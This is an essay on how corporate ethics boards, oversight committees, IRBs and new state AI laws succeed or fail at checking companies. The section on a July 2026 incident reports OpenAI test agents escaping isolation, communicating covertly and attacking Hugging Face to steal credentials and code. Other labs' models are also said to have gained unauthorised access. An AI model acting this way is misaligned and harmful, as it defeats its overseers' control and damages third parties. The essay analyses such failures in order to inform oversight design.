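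Axon's return to face recognition does not necessarily contradict the advice it accepted in 2019. The board objected partly because the technology was inaccurate, and the technology has improved since then. Smith described the Edmonton test as early research, not a product launch, and Axon said a person would review any match. A trial is also a sensible way to find out whether the cameras work in poor light or at a distance.

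It is hard to decide who should judge whether the technology is now good enough. In 2019, a board with some independence from Axon set out the problems. By 2025, most of its members had left, and no contract required Axon to show them, or anyone they trusted, that it had solved those problems. Advice that a company accepts voluntarily can therefore lose its effect too, though more slowly than advice it rejects.

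OpenAI's council has not publicly used resignation to put pressure on the company. If its members had resigned in January, they might have lost their chance to influence the erotic mode, which OpenAI shelved within three months. But they could not have known then that others would succeed after the council had failed. A reasonable compromise would be for members to agree in advance on the kind of override that would make them all resign, and to tell the company.

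### Ethics workers inside the company

An outside board usually meets a few times a year, so employees have to turn its advice into product changes. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, helps explain why this may not happen. It draws on 25 interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices that their companies had promised but not properly established.

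The workers described three main obstacles. Their companies were organised around product launches, so colleagues treated an ethical concern as a cause of delay. Managers rewarded progress they could measure, and new users are much easier to count than harms that did not occur. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on, so a worker who had spent months persuading one product manager might have to start again with another.

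These obstacles are worse for a worker who cannot block a release. Without formal authority, she depends on persuasion, so she has to protect her relationships and choose which problems are worth raising. Ali and colleagues found that people who spoke up took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

The study is good evidence of how these workers saw their jobs, but it cannot show how often companies ignored them. People who agree to an interview may be unusually frustrated, and their managers might have described the same disputes differently. The study is also partly out of date, because AI companies have grown and reorganised a great deal since 2023.

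Recent events at OpenAI suggest that ethics work can still depend on very few people. Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, left in 2026 after less than a year, one of several prominent departures as concerns about safety grew (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and OpenAI had not named a replacement (Kanchwala, *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, 2026). Many other OpenAI employees work on safety, and her departure does not show that the company ignored her. But an advisory council may struggle to follow up its recommendations if the employee who best understands them leaves.

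Wade and Yokoi suggest that a company could build a stronger ethical culture instead of having an ethics board, by training all its employees and hiring people who make good ethical judgements. In their view, a board's most important job might be to prepare the company to manage without it. Replacing the board in this way would avoid relying on part-time outsiders who know too little. But even well-trained employees would still face the obstacles that Ali and colleagues describe, including deadlines and managers who control their careers.

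### Advice that works quietly

Boards may succeed much more often than these cases suggest, since advice that managers follow may never become public. Suppose boards give companies 100 pieces of important advice, and the companies follow 80 and override 20. The true override rate is 20%, but it will look higher to outsiders if they are more likely to hear about the overrides.

| What outsiders hear about | Known cases of advice followed | Known overrides | Apparent override rate |
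|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 5% of advice followed, 60% of overrides | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| 50% of advice followed, 10% of overrides | 40 | 2 | 5% |

The second row describes a case where journalists uncover most disputes and nobody reports the successes. In the third, companies advertise the advice they accept and keep the rest secret. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI companies, so counting famous failures cannot show how often advice works.

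Even a full list of a board's recommendations and the company's responses could mislead, because companies easily follow advice they already agree with. A board could build an impressive record by never recommending anything expensive. Cases where managers wanted to do one thing but did another after hearing the advice are more informative.

OpenAI's plan for a "trusted contact" feature shows how hard it can be to tell whether advice changed a company's mind. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it was working with the well-being council and a network of physicians on a way for adults to name someone to be notified if the user might need support. The update came in February, a month after the council had failed to stop the erotic mode, so OpenAI was still using its advice on other subjects. But OpenAI had listed connections to trusted contacts among its plans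 in September 2025, before it formally launched the council. The members may have improved the feature, or even suggested it during earlier informal talks, but OpenAI's account does not show that they changed the company's mind.

Microsoft's AETHER committee is a stronger candidate for a quiet success. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, said that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations and, in other cases, had limited what customers could do with its technology. If this is right, managers gave up revenue on the advice of a group that could not force them to.

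Horvitz did not name the customers or say how much the sales were worth, so outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft would have refused them anyway for legal or commercial reasons. He also had an interest in making the committee look effective. Still, an internal committee with senior members could plausibly have this kind of influence. Its members see proposals early, know the people who make the decisions, and can object privately without embarrassing anyone, though that privacy also makes the committee hard to assess.

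### Making managers explain an override

The German pharmaceutical company Merck has a digital ethics panel that advises it on the use of data and AI. The panel has no veto, but according to Wade and Yokoi, Merck's leaders must give a written explanation if they decide not to follow its advice.

Having to write down a reason for rejecting advice can change a manager's decision before anyone reads the reason. When she responds to each objection, she may find that she has no good answer to one of them. She also has to sign a document that directors, investigators or a court might later see, which makes it riskier to dismiss a serious warning casually. The requirement applies only when the company rejects advice, so it adds no work when managers agree with the panel.

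In January 2026, OpenAI could have written to its council to defend the erotic mode on the grounds that adults should be free to choose it. To answer the warning about children, it would have had to explain how accurate its age checks were and what error rate it considered acceptable. The council could then have asked whether offering the feature justified misidentifying millions of teenagers as adults. OpenAI might still have gone ahead, but the two sides would have been arguing about a specific error rate.

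If a rule requires only a written reply, a company can satisfy it with a few vague sentences. DeepMind Health, for example, replied in writing to its panel's question about Alphabet's control without answering it. A better rule would require managers to respond to each main objection, state the evidence they relied on, and say what would make them reconsider. It would also require them to do this before the release, while the panel can still reply.

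Wade and Yokoi say that many people have praised Merck's panel, but they do not describe its leaders ever rejecting the panel's advice or writing an explanation for doing so. The requirement to explain a rejection may have discouraged overrides, or the panel may never have opposed anything that managers badly wanted. Merck could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing how many recommendations the panel makes each year and how many the company declines, with trade secrets and personal data removed. This would also give researchers some of the missing information about advice that works without becoming public.

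## Do company-made boards with binding powers do better?

Merck's leaders can reject advice, but they must explain why. Three other bodies have stronger powers. Meta has to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. The board and the committee have changed what their companies did, but there is little public evidence about the trust's influence. Each of the three gets most of its information from the company it oversees.

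| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can bind | Whether particular posts stay up | Safety measures and the release of models | The choice of most directors |
| What it can see | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Briefings from managers; the chair also gets what the company's directors get | Reports on models and safeguards |
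| Who chooses members | The board picks candidates and its trustees appoint them | The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The existing trustees |
| Money | A trust that Meta funded pays members | The company must supply staff and resources for free | Trustees receive pay but no shares |
| Who can change its powers | Meta, the board and the trustees, acting together | The company and the nonprofit, which must warn state officials of major changes | Shareholders, under terms that are not fully public |

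### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It compares each decision with Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, then upholds or overturns it. According to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must implement every ruling, including those from rapid emergency reviews and short analyses of cases in which Meta has already changed its mind. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

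Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company therefore cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the members' next payment. It can still decline to add money when the trust runs low, so the board may depend on Meta's goodwill in the long term.

The board's binding power covers very little of what Meta does. In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision about nine times out of ten, but this rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall, because the board picks difficult cases and some of its rulings concern mistakes that Meta has already admitted.

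Meta's Oversight Board can make binding rulings only on individual posts, and its broader recommendations are advisory. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, although a suspension would have done more to prevent further threats.

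Meta does accept much of the board's advice. By December 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations and Meta had implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). After a 2022 ruling on protests in Iran, for example, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%.

The 75% figure depends on what counts as implementing a recommendation. An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists the status of 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, described 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on two. The list appears to leave out recommendations that Meta had finished with earlier, so it does not contradict the 75% figure. But it does show that Meta can agree with a recommendation without having fully carried it out.

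Meta has also withheld information. In 2021, while deciding whether Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump, the board asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had made Trump's posts more visible.

Facebook also told the board that cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, affected only a small number of decisions. *The Wall Street Journal* then revealed that the system had covered millions of users. The board complained publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company admitted that its description had been wrong.

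This fits the prediction from the ten-project example that outsiders will tend to find serious problems in work the board never saw. The board's power to overturn decisions on posts did not help it discover how cross-check worked, but its freedom to publish let it embarrass Facebook afterwards. The company then asked the board to review the system, and the board eventually made more than 30 recommendations.

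### When Meta changed the rules

In January 2025 Meta rewrote some of the rules the board applies. It let users call gay people mentally ill and describe women as "household objects or property". It also stopped scanning for less severe violations and focused its automated systems on content such as terrorism, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta gave no examples or error rates to support this.

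Zuckerberg's concern was reasonable, since a company that removes posts too readily also harms people, and the board itself had often told Meta to restore posts. But the board had no vote on the new rules. It criticised them in April, more than three months after they took effect, and made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the policies on bullying and harassment.

A company that must obey rulings on individual cases can still keep control by changing the policies behind them. Meta's Oversight Board can test those policies against Meta's human rights commitments, so it is not bound entirely by how the company words them. This helps when the board reviews a single post, but the board cannot overturn a whole policy.

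In 2026 the board remained active and critical. It planned trial reviews of decisions to remove or restrict accounts, which would begin to fill the gap that the Hun Sen case exposed. In June it said an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that in September the board warned of the risks of Meta's plan to test Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries.

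In October the board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and of content about Brazil's election. Oversight Board (2026) set the statement in the context of other upcoming elections. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression. An outside board may find it hard to tell a glitch from a deliberate decision unless it can examine the company's systems itself.

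Meta argues that the board helps it make difficult decisions about content. Louise Turner (2026), writing on Meta's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the board has grown from an experiment into a model that regulators and other platforms increasingly look to. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but the board has lasted more than twice as long as DeepMind Health's panel, despite repeatedly criticising Meta.

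The Oversight Board's success may not carry over to AI safety, because Meta gives up very little when it follows a ruling on one post. A company would give up far more if a board stopped the release of a major AI model. The Oversight Board has no such power over Meta's own models.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its committee in 2024 with the power to delay releases, and put that power into agreements with two states when it reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also commits to a public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object once OpenAI had accepted their conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded that state's conditions in a memorandum signed with the nonprofit. Zico Kolter,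 who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had, according to Fortune (2025).

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

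The Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This is important because if the committee could act only when a model failed the company's tests, its power would depend on how the company designed them.

Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they receive. If managers keep the directors well informed, he will be well informed too. But in 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that they could not trust what the chief executive told them, and a right to receive the same information would not have solved that problem.

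### Has the committee used its power?

In November 2025, a reporter asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release. He declined to say, citing confidentiality (Fortune published his reply). In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models many other times. He said the company had not resisted.

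This is encouraging evidence that binding power helps. It also fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that someone who can refuse a proposal can make a subordinate produce evidence. OpenAI had a strong reason to answer the committee's questions, since it could not count on releasing the model until it answered them.

The testimony has limits, however. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that nobody outside the company knows when the committee used its powers or why. The delays may have lasted a few days or a few months. OpenAI's lack of resistance may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

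OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee exists to make costly decisions like this, but there is no public evidence that it made this one. Managers may have reached the decision on their own, or they may have expected the committee to object. Because a veto can influence a company without being used, its effects are hard to measure.

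### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's arrangements faced their hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain gives a detailed account based partly on OpenAI's own reports. By May the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had begun communicating through an improvised message board. Employees noticed but did not understand how serious it was.

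On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

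Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the warning signs. If managers knew and did not tell the committee, the case would resemble the complaints OpenAI's directors made in 2023. But the managers may not have understood the problem themselves. In that case, even if they had been completely honest, the committee would have needed its own technical staff to notice what the company had missed.

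The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees model development, so it could probably have demanded stronger isolation or better monitoring if it had known about the danger. The extent of this authority is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

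Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after being left in environments that were not properly isolated. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, but credits the company with pausing some training and promising new safeguards afterwards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger protections, both during development and before release.

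OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. California's attorney general is investigating too, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which another group of critics published in October 2026. A committee that oversees the investigation of an accident can help prevent another, but it also has to judge its own earlier oversight.

### Is the committee independent enough?

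After Sam Altman left the committee in 2024, its members were Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The Decoder reported that managers would brief them on the safety evaluations of major models. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice and said that people who would challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

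Christiano can observe the company's board but not vote on it. His appointment fulfilled a condition that the nonprofit have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

Overlapping boards may make the committee less dependent on formal briefings, because a director who helps to run the company learns things that an outsider might never hear. But the same person has to approve the company's plans as a director and then judge them critically as an overseer. Some of these directors also have financial ties to the business. *OpenAI Report Card* says D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

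The committee also appears to lack full-time staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. The attorneys general require the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit could also hire its own staff, since its stake in OpenAI was worth almost $200 billion. A few engineers who answered only to the committee would cost a tiny fraction of that and could check test results directly.

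OpenAI's leaders may not see this as the nonprofit's job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. But a body that can overrule the company on safety needs enough expertise to judge when to do so.

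The committee's strongest protection is that OpenAI made its promises to state officials. The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant governance changes. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own special voting rights. No comparable outside party oversaw the agreement between DeepMind's founders and Google.

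In its 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, though it still objected to the restructuring. The coalition now wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its powers if the company goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Public shareholders would give the directors more reason to worry about the financial cost of a delay, even though they would not control the committee.

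### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has no vote on releases, so trustees who objected to one would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or choose different directors, who could overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

This indirect power has advantages. Trustees do not have to understand every model, because they can concentrate on finding directors who will ask good questions. The directors' authority covers everything the company does, so managers cannot avoid oversight by arguing that a decision is outside the directors' remit. The disadvantage is that it works slowly. Anthropic could release a model long before the trustees had found new directors, who would still have to make their own judgement about it.

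Anthropic says the trust provides a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and helps it balance commercial success with the public good. In January 2026 the trust announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Anthropic (2026) called the trust "an independent body". Anthropic chose the original trustees, but they were to elect their own successors, so the company has less influence over new members than DeepMind had over new members of its health panel.

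Trustees reportedly receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which lets them take the work seriously but also gives them something to lose. Their terms last only one year, but other trustees decide on renewals, so Anthropic cannot simply drop a critic at the end of a term. Trustees cannot directly hold company stock, so they do not profit when its price rises.

The trust cannot easily check whether the company tells it everything important, because managers prepare the reports that trustees receive. The directors the trust elects can ask for more, so their willingness to ask is especially important.

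### Can the founders or shareholders weaken the trust?

Anthropic set out its voting arrangements in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. As Fortune reported that month, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

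The founders can argue that this protects Anthropic's mission. Public shareholders might otherwise demand faster releases or sell the company to someone less careful. The founders' vote makes that very hard, and the trust can appoint directors who supervise the founders.

But the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. If the trustees ever tried to remove them, it would matter who could change the trust's powers. According to Fortune, those powers have no end date, but Anthropic can amend them. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a safeguard in case the experimental arrangement went wrong.

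How much protection the trustees have would depend on the size of the majority and on whether the founders' special share counts in the vote. If it does count, the founders could always block a change they disliked. To force one through, they would need help from other shareholders:

| Majority needed to change the trust | Share of the other votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | None |
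| Two thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

At a threshold of 85%, the trustees would be fairly safe unless most outside investors sided with the founders. Those investors could do so if the trust tried to stop a very profitable model, which is the kind of dispute it exists for. At a simple majority, the founders could weaken the trust on their own. Yoshino and Lemos, the members of Meta's Oversight Board who criticised the trust's secrecy, are therefore right that Anthropic should publish the governing agreement.

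There is little public evidence about the trust's independence because it has had no publicly known serious dispute with the founders. The trust may have prevented disputes by choosing directors whom managers listen to, or it may have agreed with the company. A long period without a public dispute therefore proves very little, though a public disagreement that the trustees won would be strong evidence of independence.

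### How much difference does a veto make?

An advisory board can prevent a dangerous release only if the release falls within its remit, the board learns about the danger, the board decides to object, and the company follows its advice. Giving the board a veto removes only the last of these conditions.

Suppose a board's remit covers 80% of dangerous releases, the board learns of the danger in time in half of those cases, and it objects in 70% of the cases it learns about. If the company follows its advice half the time, the board prevents 14% of dangerous releases. A veto that the company always obeys would raise this to 28%. Full information without a veto would also raise it to 28%, and having both would raise it to 56%.

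The calculation treats the conditions as separate, but in practice they affect one another. A veto may get a board better information, as OpenAI's committee found when its questions delayed releases. It may also make managers more guarded, as the friendly-boards model predicts. Kolter's testimony supports the idea that a veto improves information, but he could only describe requests for information he knew he needed.

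A binding board also needs a standard to apply. Meta's board can compare a post with written rules, so Meta and its users can argue about whether the board applied them correctly. OpenAI's mission is much vaguer. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claim to benefit humanity. Managers could sincerely argue that a release benefits humanity because it will speed up medical research, while an overseer could argue that it doesn't because it might help criminals. A committee that has agreed in advance which risks are unacceptable will find it easier to reject a release and to defend that decision if the company calls it arbitrary.

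Companies may also be more willing to give a board binding power when its decisions have little effect on their business. Meta volunteered to follow its board's rulings on individual posts but kept control of its policies. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it gave its committee power over valuable models in 2024, before Delaware's attorney general began reviewing its restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later made that power harder to withdraw, which they could insist on because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured.

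## Does review required by law avoid the same failures?

Unlike the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI, a legislature can require outside review even if a company doesn't want it. American medical research has worked this way for decades. Researchers who want to test a new drug or device on people need approval from an ethics board, and their employer cannot overrule a refusal. But the board still depends largely on what researchers tell it. The new state AI laws share that weakness, and none of them gives a reviewer a veto.

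### A refusal that the institution must accept

Medical research ethics boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, lets a board approve a study, require changes or reject it. According to the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, officials at the institution may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one the board hasn't approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* contains the same restriction for federally funded research.

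Once a study begins, the board must review it at least once a year, may send someone to observe it, and can suspend approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, none of whom should have a conflict of interest with the project (Kutz, *Human Subjects Research*, 2009).

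These powers are much stronger than those of most company ethics boards, but they cover a narrow set of questions. The FDA tells boards to weigh the risks to participants and not the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board with the same remit at an AI company could protect volunteers who tested a chatbot, but it could not consider what might happen when millions of people used the chatbot. A law that copied the veto would need to give AI reviewers a broader remit.

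### The undercover test

In January 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began testing whether it could deceive the legally required review system. Kutz, who led the GAO's special investigations, reported the results to a House subcommittee in March 2009.

GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox as its address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device closely matched the FDA's examples of significant-risk products. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague research plan and forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher. They sent the plan to three real commercial boards, chosen because they asked for less initial paperwork than others.

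One board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board did not assess the risk further because the investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, but never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the research plan.

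The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of the third board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV.

The investigators had looked for boards with light paperwork, so a third of all boards would not necessarily have approved the study. But the result does show that a company needs only one careless board. If each board has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous study, and the boards decide independently and do not learn about one another's refusals, a company that can try five boards has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. An AI company that could choose among competing reviewers would have the same advantage.

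The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day.

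The officials did not think more checking would be worthwhile, because they expected the later application for federal money to expose most frauds. They may be right, but a company can use official recognition for other purposes. One of the boards that rejected the fake device said the HHS approval number had made the company look more credible.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, which admitted to "vulnerabilities" and said it was reforming its review process. Real researchers had also named the board as the reviewer in more than 70 other applications to HHS. In July 2009 a new FDA rule required every board that reviewed FDA-regulated products to register, but GAO's fake board had registered without difficulty, so registration alone would not have exposed it.

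A well-known AI company is unlikely to forge a scientist's credentials, but it could easily describe a safety test more favourably than the results justify. The two careful boards protected themselves by asking for documents that would exist if the applicant's claims were true. Their veto gave the request force, because the applicant could not legally begin without an approval. This supports Aghion and Tirole's argument that someone who can refuse a proposal can demand evidence first, although the board that gave its approval had the same power and did not use it.

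### Who checks the boards?

Fourteen years later the federal government was still inspecting few boards. HHS oversees about 2,300 of them in the United States, and one of its agencies aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The FDA also inspects boards, and both agencies can investigate complaints, but neither had worked out how many inspections were needed.

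Most boards belong to universities, but GAO also examined how two large for-profit boards had come to dominate the commercial market, as JD Supra reported. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity investors had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Warren had requested the investigation and was already critical of the industry, but the concern is reasonable because a commercial board that rejects too many studies may lose customers to a faster or more lenient competitor.

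Payment does not fully explain why boards fail, because the two that rejected GAO's fake device were also commercial. They may have cared about their reputations or employed better reviewers. University boards have a conflict of interest too, because their universities want the grants and prestige that research brings.

The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* reports that GAO concluded the agencies had not assessed the boards' effectiveness, although the FDA's rules date from 1981. It is therefore unclear how well any of the boards protect people, and the case for legally required review rests mainly on the powers it gives reviewers.

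### What the state AI laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. The laws' main requirements cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

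These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only Illinois will require an independent audit, starting in 2028. The table compares these laws with medical review and with Demis Hassabis's proposal for a national standards body.

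| Form of review | Who picks and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical review board | The institution runs its own board or hires a commercial one | What researchers submit, plus anything the board demands or observes | The study cannot start, or must stop |
| California's SB 53 | No outside reviewer is required; state officials receive reports | Published frameworks and the developer's incident reports | The state can seek a fine if the developer broke the rules |
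| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, but incident reports arrive sooner | The same |
| Illinois audit | The developer picks and pays the auditor | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes the findings, and the state can seek a fine for violations |
| Hassabis's standards body | A new body does the testing, mostly with industry money | Models, up to 30 days before release | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the US |

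Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. DeepMind Health's panel had asked whether voluntary promises would hold if Alphabet decided otherwise. Under these laws, a developer that breaks its published promises risks a penalty. But the developer writes its own framework and decides in it when a model counts as dangerous. It can also weaken the framework later, though in Illinois it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies may respond to the threat of fines by promising less.

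Incident reports also depend on what a company notices and how the law defines an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

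The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a borderline case. The theft of credentials and code would count as catastrophic damage only if the losses exceeded $1 billion, so the state would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The 72-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI discover the problem sooner, because it runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

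Illinois will also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before a model is released, though the developer still decides what to assess.

### How independent is an auditor the company pays?

The Illinois audit is the closest American law has come to giving an AI reviewer independent access to information. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law and any other material they reasonably need. Developers may require them to read documents on company premises, restrict their note-taking and impose confidentiality. These restrictions can protect trade secrets, but strict limits on notes would make it harder to compare thousands of pages of evidence.

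Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. But a developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would lower its chance of keeping that client for another five years from 80% to 40%. That report would cost the auditor $2 million in expected fees, even though nobody had offered it money for a favourable one.

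Illinois could remove this incentive by choosing the auditors itself and charging developers for them. It already plans to divide the cost of administering the law among large developers, and it could collect the auditors' fees the same way. The state would have to find auditors with enough expertise, but developers could no longer choose a lenient one.

The auditor assesses whether a developer has met the law's safety framework requirements and how good its internal controls are. An auditor might therefore find that a developer had carefully followed a weak framework. The report would still be useful, because the auditor must describe any material failure to comply, explain it and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

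A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue, and the largest developers earn far more. Publicity may be the stronger penalty, because outsiders are much more likely to learn of a bad finding when the report must be public.

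### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body to test the most capable AI models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the SEC. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have companies share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States.

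The AI watchdog that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has called for would test whether models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceive people or evade safeguards. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that a majority of its board would be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. In his essay, Hassabis promised only that the board would include independent experts, and he did not explain who would choose them.

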